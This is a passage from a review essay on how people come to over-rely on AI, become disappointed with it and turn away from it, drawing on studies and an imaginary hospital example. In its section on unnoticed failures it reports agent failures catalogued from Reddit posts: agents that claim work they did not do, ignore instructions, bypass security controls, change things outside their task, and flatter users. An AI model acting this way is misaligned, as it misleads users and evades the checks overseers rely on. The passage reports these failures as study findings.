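The model also shows that better AI may not close the gap between ability and opportunity. It can make the work worse if the AI becomes good enough for a worker to stop doing the task herself but still succeeds less often than she does. Suppose a fast worker is bad at checking (α = 0.1) and loses only 1 point by doing the task by hand. If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, working by hand is worth more to her than delegating without checking (3.5 points against 3.1), and she succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, delegating without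 checking becomes worth 3.8 points to her, so she switches and her success rate falls to 70 per cent. Her employer's payoff falls from 7.2 points to 6.2.

The worker isn't disappointed, because she expected the AI to fail 35 times in 100 and it did. Her employer may have expected something else, particularly if it judges her by results and doesn't see how she gets them. If most over-reliance were like this, the five-link claim would hold only with different people at different links, with workers over-relying and managers losing trust.

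Real workers are unlikely to know their costs and benefits as well as the model assumes. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate more, and that quality suffers for more of them. They also cite studies in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, where opportunity is most likely to exceed ability, even when the AI was less accurate.

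Huang and colleagues show how an employer might fit the model to data, using one clinician from a collection of chest X-ray readings. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 per cent of 38 cases when working alone and 39.5 per cent when working with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone managed 36.8 per cent. According to the model, the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. But the drop in agreement is a difference of two cases, and they offer the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

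### How unchecked use could spread

The worker in that model decides alone, but a doctor in a real department can see what her colleagues do. If they all clear the scan list by four o'clock without opening the images, she looks slow if she opens each one.

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas simulates 400 workers deciding how to use an AI over 100 rounds. In each round, every worker either works alone, accepts the AI's answer, or verifies it. Workers keep a running estimate of the AI's quality and tend to choose the option they expect to give the best result for the least effort. Verifying an answer shows them how good it was, but accepting it unchecked leaves them with a less precise and more favorable impression. Workers who stop verifying are therefore slower to discover that the AI is poor.

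Biswas then made accepting unchecked answers more attractive to workers the more their neighbours had done so in the previous round. With a poor AI and hard tasks, workers checked answers 29 per cent of the time without this influence and 0.2 per cent of the time at the strongest influence tested, although the AI's quality and the workers' skill were the same. The over-reliance score, which counts an unchecked wrong answer as 1 and an unchecked partly right answer as a half, rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

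When simulated workers saw only how the AI had performed for their neighbours, their opinions of it converged, but the average over-reliance score stayed at about 0.30. The score rose when workers could see others accepting answers unchecked and this made the behaviour more attractive to them.

This result comes from a simulation, not from observing a workplace. Biswas assumed that people are influenced by their colleagues' behaviour, so the result shows that copying would be enough to make checking collapse if people copy in this way, but not that they do. Biswas describes the model as a theoretical tool rather than a forecast, and suggests experiments that vary whether people can see their colleagues' checking.

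The two models differ on how suddenly over-reliance appears. In the model by Huang and colleagues, each worker switches abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating it once delegation is even slightly more beneficial. In Biswas's simulation, checking declines gradually as the influence of colleagues grows. Both could be right, since a department would show a gradual decline if its workers each switched abruptly but at different points. A manager would find a gradual decline harder to notice.

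The simulation also gives some support to the idea that overextension leads to over-reliance. Task difficulty had the largest effect on the over-reliance score, which rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest when the AI was poor. With a good AI, the score on the hardest tasks was 0.16. Part of the difference between the two AIs arises because a worse AI gives people more wrong answers to accept.

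### Counting over-reliance case by case

That arithmetic makes over-reliance hard to measure. Researchers usually address this by having people answer on their own, showing them the advice, and then recording their final answer. In each case, the initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong.

Researchers use such records to calculate two measures, which Biswas traces to Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The ideal for both is 100 per cent. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

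Suppose a doctor in the imaginary hospital reads 200 adult scans and 200 scans of children in this way. On her own she is right 88 per cent of the time for both. The software is right for 95 per cent of the adults and 70 per cent of the children, as before.

| Doctor's first reading | Software's reading | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 170 | 124 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 |
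| Right | Wrong | 6 | 52 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 8 |

When she is wrong and the software is right, she switches to its reading 75 per cent of the time (her relative AI reliance). When she is right and the software is wrong, she keeps her own reading 50 per cent of the time (her relative self-reliance). Both rates are the same for adults and children. Her final readings for adults are right in 188 of 200 cases (94 per cent), which is better than she manages alone. For children, they are right in 162 cases (81 per cent), which is worse than she manages alone.

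The relative measures are the same for adults and children because they describe the doctor's habits. The number of wrong readings she accepts rises from 7 to 34 because it also depends on how often the software is wrong. A hospital needs the relative measures to train its doctors and the count to know how many patients are at risk.

The two relative measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance, meaning people took more of the good advice, compared with explanations that listed the important features of a case. But they also lowered relative self-reliance, meaning people resisted less of the bad advice, by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation.

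An overall figure for appropriate reliance can hide over-reliance because it combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people accepted most of the wrong advice. They overrode it in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

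Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for recording how often they follow its advice, though it is easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

Many studies don't record an initial answer before showing the AI's advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists assessed breast images with risk estimates from a language model. It counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, though some trainees might have given the same wrong answer without the AI. But people who record a diagnosis first may defend it more stubbornly than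 those who see the advice straight away. Raees and Papangelis find little research on whether these measures are valid across fields.

At work, there is usually no record of what people would have done without the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* analyses 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Three language models sorted the reports by whether someone had relied on AI without adequate checking. The number of incidents involving such reliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, and they remained a substantial share of the total. But nobody files a report when a person checks an answer and corrects it, so the database can't show how often people over-rely.

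### Evidence that people rely too little

Not every experiment finds that people accept bad advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

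The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two AI suggestions would have reached only 77.6 per cent. Over-reliance, measured as giving up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer, was rare, at 1.7 per cent of the cases where teams had started out right. Under-reliance, measured as failing to take correct AI advice, was more than twice as common, at 3.9 per cent of the cases where the advice would have helped.

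As the paper describes it, the 1.7 per cent is a share of all the questions that teams had right at first, including those where the AI teammates agreed with them and couldn't have misled them. The error rate would be higher if it counted only the questions where the AI was wrong, as relative self-reliance does. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10 per cent of the time.

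Under-reliance also depended heavily on the AI teammates' answers. When one AI confirmed the team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. This counts as under-reliance because the team ignored good advice, but the team was also over-relying on the AI that was wrong.

In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in one, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3 per cent of the time. The AI was right in 73.4 per cent of those cases. If every accepted wrong answer counts as over-reliance, the rest would be over-reliance on a large scale, even though players with no answer of their own lost nothing by accepting the AI's and a wrong answer in a quiz harms nobody. In medicine, a wrong answer can harm a patient, and a doctor who does not know what a scan shows can ask a colleague instead of relying on the AI.

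The tournaments also tested delegation itself. On another type of question, AI teammates could buzz in and answer without asking anyone, and the human players could only mute them for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73 per cent of their decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had already lost them points. Some delay was unavoidable, because the ideal assumes perfect knowledge of how the AI would perform, and a team can't learn that a teammate is unreliable until it makes mistakes. Still, people who did well at judging answers in front of them were slower to withdraw authority from an AI that acted on its own.

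Conditions favoured the players. They were experts who enjoyed the game, gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and found out soon afterwards who had been right. They improved with practice. When the two AI teammates disagreed, players picked the correct one 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later. The doctors in the imaginary hospital get no such feedback, since a child whose pneumonia they missed may turn up weeks later at another hospital or not at all.

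*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two would have done alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work to newer studies and puts the shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). AI agents find its studies and extract the numbers with minimal human involvement, so its own results could be affected by over-reliance on AI.

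These averages don't show that people over-rely. A doctor might be right 88 per cent of the time on her own and 92 per cent with software that is right 95 per cent of the time. The software has helped her, but she still does worse than the software alone. She would have done better by accepting more of its advice, so her problem is under-reliance.

Vaccaro and colleagues also separated the experiments by whether the AI or the people did better alone, and those results are harder to reconcile with the five-link claim. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but it did better than the people alone when the people were better. An overextended system often does a task worse than the person using it, as the hospital's software does with children. Under the five-link claim, AI should make people perform worse on such tasks, but on average it helped them.

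An average gain can still contain serious over-reliance in particular cases, as it did for the students in the flight simulator. The gain may also depend on people knowing roughly where the AI is weak. The brand strategy case was beyond GPT-4 but about as complex as the tasks it did well, and the consultants who used GPT-4 for it did worse than those who worked without it. An AI that is plainly worse than its user may be fairly harmless, since the user has reason to keep checking. The risk is greater when people have come to trust a system on one kind of task and then give it another that looks the same to them.

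## When failure leads to disappointment

Over-reliance alone doesn't lower anyone's opinion of a system. For months, the doctors in the imaginary hospital were content with the software while accepting readings that were wrong for 30 in every 100 children. They could be disappointed only once they found out that it did worse than they expected, and even then they might have blamed themselves.

### Performance and expectation

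Consumer researchers explain disappointment with expectation-disconfirmation theory. Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) sets out a version in which a customer's satisfaction depends on what she expected of a product and how far its performance departed from that. This departure is called disconfirmation, and it is negative if the product did worse than expected. Her satisfaction then affects her attitude to the product and whether she intends to buy it again. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu vaccination, and the results supported it both for people who had the vaccine and for people who didn't.

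Suppose two doctors use the hospital's software on children, for whom it is right 70% of the time. The first expected 95%, its accuracy for adults. The second had heard that such software performs poorly on children and expected 75%. The software falls 25 points short of the first doctor's expectation and 5 points short of the second's, so the first is more disappointed, although both received equally good readings.

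This result depends on an assumption, because a high expectation can also improve a person's opinion of what she gets. A simple way to write the model is to add the two influences together:

satisfaction = *a*·*E* + *b*·(*P* − *E*)

*E* is the expected performance, *P* the actual performance, and *a* and *b* are positive weights. The formula is equivalent to *b*·*P* + (*a* − *b*)·*E*, so a higher expectation lowers satisfaction only if *b* is larger than *a*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, the doctor who expected 95 scores 4 and the doctor who expected 75 scores 12. With the weights swapped, they score 52 and 44, so the doctor who expected more is more satisfied.

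Psychologists call the first pattern contrast and the second assimilation. Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory* explains that people may rely on their initial expectations when a technology is too complex for them to evaluate. A manager who can't judge a market forecast may think well of it because she expected it to be good. Bad experiences also affect satisfaction more than good ones do. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use*, a field study of 1,113 people at two points in time, concludes that a model needs to combine assimilation and contrast with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains.

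Bhattacherjee applied the theory to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001). He distinguished accepting a system from continuing to use it, and surveyed online banking users about whether they intended to continue. Their intention depended on how satisfied they were and how useful they thought the system was, and both of these partly depended on whether it had met their expectations. A disappointed user may therefore keep using a system that she still finds useful enough.

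The theory has trouble with low expectations. According to TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, people are unlikely to be satisfied when a product is as bad as they feared. Researchers have therefore proposed other standards of comparison, such as what people want or their past experience with similar products. The evidence is also patchier than the theory's popularity suggests. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, calls the evidence on processes such as this one "heterogeneous or even missing".

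### Disappointment and betrayal

People sometimes react to a failure as if someone had wronged them. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting a person from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours reputedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which is why they can betray you.

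Philosophers disagree about which of these reactions makes sense towards AI. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, because it has no feelings towards its users and can't be held responsible for what it does. On his view, a doctor who feels betrayed by X-ray software is either mistaken or really complaining about the people who made or bought it. C. Thi Nguyen defines trust more broadly, as no longer questioning whether something will work. A climber can trust a rope in this sense and feel betrayed if it snaps, even though the rope has no intentions.

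Nguyen's account fits the doctors who stopped looking at the scans. It also explains why, having organised their work around not checking, they might feel something stronger than a customer whose toaster burns the bread. Ryan's account is more useful for deciding what they should do next, because it directs their complaint at people. If the manufacturer hid the software's poor results on children, the doctors have reason to doubt its claims about adults too.

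### Changing expectations without changing the system

If expectations cause disappointment, changing them should change how people feel about the same system. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add the meetings to the user's calendar. In a pretest, people expected it to be right about 75 per cent of the time. The researchers set its accuracy to 50 per cent so that it would disappoint most users.

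The researchers made two versions, each of which got ten out of 20 emails right. One highlighted too much, marking eight emails that contained no request and missing two that did. The other highlighted too little, with two wrong highlights and eight missed requests. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 325 participants.

| | Highlights too much | Highlights too little |
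|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy people expected | 76% | 75% |
| Accuracy people perceived afterwards | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance (1 to 7) among people with no preparation | 6.07 before, 6.02 after | 5.38 before, 4.56 after |

The version that highlighted too much hardly disappointed anyone, although it was wrong half the time. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the other version, since designers commonly believe that visible mistakes annoy users more than omissions do. They suspect that the effort needed to recover from each kind of error explains the result. A user can quickly ignore a wrong highlight, but after a missed request she has to read the email more carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

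Although the two versions were equally accurate, the first detected 71 per cent of meeting requests and the second only 38 per cent. The scale on which people rated accuracy ended at "always correctly detects meetings", so they may have given a fair answer to the question they were asked. The error counts also imply that the first group had seven requests among its 20 emails and the second had 13, which would have meant more work for the second group.

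The researchers also prepared some people for the assistant's mistakes by showing them a gauge that read 50 per cent accuracy, examples of how the assistant classified sentences, or a slider for making it highlight more or less. Other participants saw combinations of these, but the researchers left them out of the comparison because they had started with different levels of acceptance. With the version that missed many requests, prepared people afterwards scored 5.23 for acceptance and 4.43 for satisfaction, compared with 4.56 and 3.86 for unprepared people. With the version that highlighted too much, preparation made no significant difference, as the theory predicts if there was little disappointment to prevent.

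This is decent evidence that expectations matter, but only 23 unprepared people used the version that missed many requests. The slider seemed to help most, and it also gave people a feeling of control, so lower expectations may not explain the whole improvement. In a separate test, people who had seen the gauge still put the assistant's accuracy at about 68 per cent on average, so the gauge did not fully convince them.

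Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, changed only how they described the system. In the first of three studies, 140 people planned a holiday by chatting with what they thought was an AI agent, but customer-service workers were typing its replies. The researchers told some participants that the agent was modelled on a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, which both suggest competence. They told others it was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and gave a fifth group no description. The workers didn't know which description each participant had read.

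Before the chat, people who had read a description of the agent as competent expected it to be more usable than the comparison group did (3.10 against 2.41 on a scale from 1 to 5). Afterwards, they rated it as less usable than the comparison group did (3.58 against 4.02) and were less willing to keep using it (3.42 against 4.25). The researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words used in the chats, so the difference in ratings probably came from what people expected.

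Even so, people given the competent descriptions weren't disappointed on average. Their usability ratings rose by about half a point after the chat, compared with 1.6 points for people who had expected a toddler or a teenager. The study shows that people like a system less when it surprises them less pleasantly, but not that they turn against a system that falls short. The workers were also good at the task, so the result might have been very different with an agent that booked the wrong flight.

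Assimilation also occurred, for warmth. People were more willing to cooperate with an agent that sounded warm, such as the toddler or the travel assistant, than with one that sounded cold (4.23 against 3.85). A high expectation of warmth could therefore improve how people responded to a chat even when another high expectation made their response worse.

In the second study, 120 people read either no description of the agent or one that presented it as something between a toddler and a trained professional. Willingness to keep using the agent was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. People who had read no description thought afterwards that the agent was about as competent as a recent graduate. Calling it a professional therefore seems to have left people almost as willing to keep using it as describing it accurately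 did. Most of the benefit came from the toddler description, which set expectations far too low.

The third study asked 80 other people how likely they were to try an agent, without letting them use it. Their average rating was 2.95 out of 5 for agents described as competent and 1.5 for those described as incompetent. So describing a system as highly competent attracts users but lowers their opinion of it later.

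A vendor may accept that trade. To use invented numbers, suppose that describing a system as competent persuades 60 people in 100 to try it and 30 of them keep it, while a more modest description persuades 20 to try it and 16 keep it. The first description gains the vendor 14 more lasting users but disappoints 30 people instead of four. The vendor makes more money, while the harm falls on the disappointed users, and on other vendors if those users come to doubt AI in general. When Khadpe and colleagues had people rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots, the ratings put the competence they suggested at about the level of a recent graduate or a trained professional.

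### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Someone who has watched an AI system draw a complicated diagram will expect it to be able to draw a simple one. But AI abilities are uneven, so it may fail, and that failure is likely to be especially disappointing.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson studied people using an automated aid to spot targets on a screen. In their first experiment, the aid missed either targets that were easy to see or ones that were hard to see. In the second, it made errors either on hard cases only or on both hard and easy ones. People who saw it fail on easy cases trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more often on hard cases, where they most needed help, and did worse overall.

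Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result with current AI. They cite two other studies in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy. Their 577 participants, all US adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

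Participants could then pay to use the tool on new diagrams, winning 50 cents for each success. They bid the most they were willing to pay, and a computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they used the tool at that price. Because the bid didn't affect the price, participants did best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong had little effect. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance.

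The bids also fell less than the tool's success rate did. A person who cares only about her average winnings would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. Bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents therefore suggest that people expected the tool to succeed 54, 48 and 42 per cent of the time, after watching it succeed 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. The success rate fell by 40 points from the best group to the worst, while people's apparent confidence fell by 12. These percentages are rough, because caution about losing money or doubts about their own instructions may have lowered people's bids. Still, people who watched the tool fail half the time kept some confidence in it.

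The two experiments' results may differ because the failures were easier to predict in the later one. The errors were all at one end of the difficulty range, and the diagrams came roughly in order, so people could see where the tool would fail. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors once they understand it, just as they trust a calculator that can't hold a conversation. They propose testing this with errors that follow a less obvious pattern, which they expect would lower reliance more.

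Another possibility is that people have got used to AI failing at easy things. An exploratory comparison found that, among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams did lower bids significantly more than five errors on hard ones. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered people's general view of how useful AI was to them slightly more, so a person might think less of AI and still pay the same to use it.

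The hospital's software might fail in a way that combines the most damaging conditions from both experiments. A doctor who sees it miss a large, obvious pneumonia has seen it fail at something she finds easy. Unless someone tells her that its errors are concentrated among children, she can't see the pattern and may conclude that it could miss anything.

### Failures that nobody notices

The software misreads 60 of the hospital's 200 children each month. If only one in 20 of those errors is discovered, the doctors hear of three, and the software appears to be right for 98.5 per cent of children, better than the 95 per cent they expected. A very poor system can therefore exceed expectations while most of its failures go undiscovered.

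Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied which failures of AI agents people notice. From 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, they used a language model to identify 4,367 in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Agents had kept running without making progress, ignored instructions, or reported doing things they had not done. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, a scheme they call MANDATE.

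They then gave 73 experienced users written scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five categories from 1 to 5 for how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, people tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed). Bypassing a security control was rated hard to notice and had a severity of 4.24, while an agent being wrong about which tools it had was rated 1.83 for severity.

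MANDATE deliberately excludes pure limits of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. An agent that deletes files without asking may be able to do the job its user wanted. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about systems given tasks beyond their ability, though a failure of ability can be just as hard to spot if the output looks finished. The severity ratings are also partly guesses, because only 187 of the 365 came from people who said they had experienced the failure they rated.

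Those 187 ratings do not fit the five-link claim well. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. One participant found that an agent had changed things outside its task, discarded the changes and redid the work personally. They rated the failure as slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. But all the participants were experienced users, and most used agents very often, so people who had given up on agents after a bad failure were unlikely to be among them.

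Participants also forgot failures they had noticed. When the researchers asked them at the start to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind MANDATE covers. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. A minor disappointment may not last long enough to affect what someone delegates next month. (Mittal and colleagues build on earlier research into "delegation regret", which users often feel when an agent oversteps its authority, even if it completes the task.)

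Users can overlook a failure even while they are working with the system. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand, such a developer would spend 119 minutes on it with AI, then guess that it takes about 149 minutes by hand.

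As far as these developers could tell, AI had almost met their expectations. The result was actually 43 percentage points worse than their forecast, which should have badly disappointed them according to the theory. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

METR's February 2026 follow-up suggests that the tools had improved. It estimated that AI made developers from the original trial 18 per cent faster and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown. METR also considered the estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. This probably made AI look less helpful than it was. It also shows that these developers were far from abandoning AI, despite the first trial's findings.

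Teams can also misjudge their results. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes experiments in which people designed truss bridges. Teams with AI did better at first than teams without it, but later did only as well or worse. Strong teams in particular suffered from mental overload and misplaced confidence, which the university calls an "illusion of success".

### When people blame themselves

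Even someone who notices a bad result may not blame the AI. In Carnegie Mellon University's experiments on decision-making, people often blamed themselves for an AI's poor performance. That affected their self-confidence and their willingness to accept or reject its suggestions, and they could end up in a vicious cycle of relying on bad advice.

A 2022 experiment by Chong and colleagues, which appears to be the work behind this summary, helps explain the cycle. Whether people accepted the AI's suggestions depended more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. Suppose a trainee doctor follows the software's wrong reading of a scan and blames herself. She now trusts her own judgment less, so she relies more on the software for the next scan, and if it is wrong again, she has even more reason to doubt herself. Repeated failure makes her rely on the software more,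 when under the five-link claim she should rely on it less.

Blame is harder to assign with chatbots and agents because the user writes the instructions. When an answer is bad, the system may be incapable of the task, or the user may have asked badly. Anthis and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment: when participants judged how hard a diagram would be, they could answer that the AI could do it but they couldn't work out the right instruction. Someone who believes this will try to improve their instructions, and may spend hours on a task the system can't do however it is instructed.

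Self-blame is sometimes correct. The doctor who sent a child home without looking at the scan neglected her job, and admitting it might lead her to check the next one. She could also blame the managers, who ran the software on children without knowing whether it worked on them. If the doctors agree that the managers caused the failure, they can stop using the software for children and keep it for adults, but if they blame the software, they have to decide how much of its other work to doubt.

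## How disappointment becomes distrust, and how far it spreads

A doctor who blames the software for a missed pneumonia may trust it less, which can bring her trust closer to the software's actual reliability. She may go further and distrust it, guarding against its failures by reading each scan before she sees its answer. She may also judge it untrustworthy, meaning that no one should trust it, which would lead her to warn a colleague in another hospital not to buy it.

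A person can have little trust in a system without distrusting it. A doctor on her first day with a new system has little trust in it but no reason to expect it to fail. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, define distrust as hesitance to rely on AI and associate it with scepticism, wariness and vigilance. They draw on Lewicki and colleagues' (1998) account of trust in organisations, in which a person with high trust and high distrust pursues opportunities while watching for risks. The five-link claim requires a less discriminating distrust, which spreads from tasks the system did badly to tasks it does well.

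Questionnaires don't separate trust and distrust well. Peters and Scharlau repeatedly asked 131 people how much they trusted and distrusted an AI's advice, with one question for each. People who scored high on one usually scored low on the other, but they may just have treated the distrust question as the reverse of the trust question.

### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

It can be sensible to give a failure more weight than a success. If a doctor expects the software to be right 95 times in 100, she learns almost nothing from one more correct reading. An error is a surprise, and should change her estimate about 19 times as much (the ratio of 95 to 5). But people seem to give failures even more weight than this. Under what psychologists call the asymmetry principle, which Peters and Scharlau trace to Slovic (1993), trust is hard to gain and easy to lose, while distrust seems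 to be easy to gain and hard to lose.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect of giving failures more weight than successes. Let trust *t* be a number between 0 and 1 that rises by 0.05(1 − *t*) after each success and falls by 0.3*t* after each failure. A single failure then lowers a person's trust from 0.90 to 0.63, and it takes 26 successes in a row to bring it back to 0.90.

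In the long run, trust settles around the level where the average gain equals the average loss. If the system is right with probability *p*, that is where

0.05*p*(1 − *t*) = 0.3(1 − *p*)*t*

Trust in a system that is right 95 per cent of the time settles near 0.76. Suppose a manager changes the system's workload so that a fifth of its tasks are ones it gets right only half the time. Its overall success rate falls by nine percentage points, to 86 per cent, and trust settles near 0.51, a drop of 0.25.

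Suppose that failures had the same weight as successes, so that trust fell by 0.05*t* after each failure. A person whose trust dropped from 0.90 after a failure would need eight successes to recover, and in the long run trust would settle at the success rate, which is 0.95 before the manager's decision and 0.86 after it. The heavier weight on failures therefore makes people trust a good system too little before anyone overextends it, and nearly triples the loss of trust when someone does.

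Trust can also stop recovering altogether, because in the model it rises only when a person sees the system succeed, and someone who has stopped using the system no longer sees that. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* cites research by Lee and Moray, who found that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Suppose a doctor stops using the software when her trust falls below 0.4. If her trust starts at 0.76, one error lowers it to 0.53, and she stops only if another error follows within the next two readings. If it starts at 0.51, a single error lowers it to 0.36 and she stops immediately.

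After that she sees no successes, so her trust stays at 0.36 however good the software is on adults, and even if the manufacturer fixes it for children. Distrust like hers stops a doctor from collecting the evidence that would change her mind, while a doctor who trusts the software too much keeps using it and may eventually notice her mistake.

### Algorithm aversion

People may give failures extra weight because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any error looks like a malfunction. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. They considered the aid reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

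Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, describe a driver who leaves his usual route to avoid traffic and arrives late. If the detour was his own idea, he dismisses the mistake. If his GPS suggested it, he may be reluctant to use the GPS again. They tested whether people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In the first of five experiments, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used data such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to predict how well real students had later done compared with their classmates. A statistical model used the same data to predict the same outcome. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the results, another saw the model's 15 predictions and the results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped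 the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

The model predicted better than people did in all five experiments. Yet people who had seen it perform, even those who had watched it beat the human, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who hadn't. The other experiments had between 206 and 1,036 participants, and two of them used predictions about the rankings of US states instead of predictions about students. In one experiment people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

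This experiment comes close to testing the last link of the five-link claim, because people rejected a model that was better than they were, and the researchers compared them with people who had not seen it make errors. But people rejected the model for the same task on which it had made those errors. Participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so they couldn't use the model for only some of them.

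In the experiment, people rejected the model after seeing it make the ordinary errors that any forecaster makes. Nobody had relied on it or given it work beyond its ability, so neither overextension nor over-reliance is necessary for abandonment. They may still make it more likely by producing more errors and worse ones.

In seven pre-registered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. A doctor whose colleague misses a pneumonia expects him to look harder next time, but she may not expect software to improve after the same mistake. She is right if the hospital runs the same version all year, but not if the manufacturer retrains it on the cases it missed.

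The harm outside the laboratory is harder to establish. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by the team behind the 2015 experiments, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, although they may also have been better run in other ways.

People can also reject an algorithm without having seen it fail. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other reasons, including ethical concerns about high-risk decisions and difficulty understanding how an algorithm works. A high rate of rejected advice is therefore weak evidence of lost trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public rejected correct algorithmic advice 45.1 per cent of the time, and participants from the US military academy at West Point did so 44.4 per cent of the time. The study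 counts every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but acknowledges that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

### Whether trust recovers

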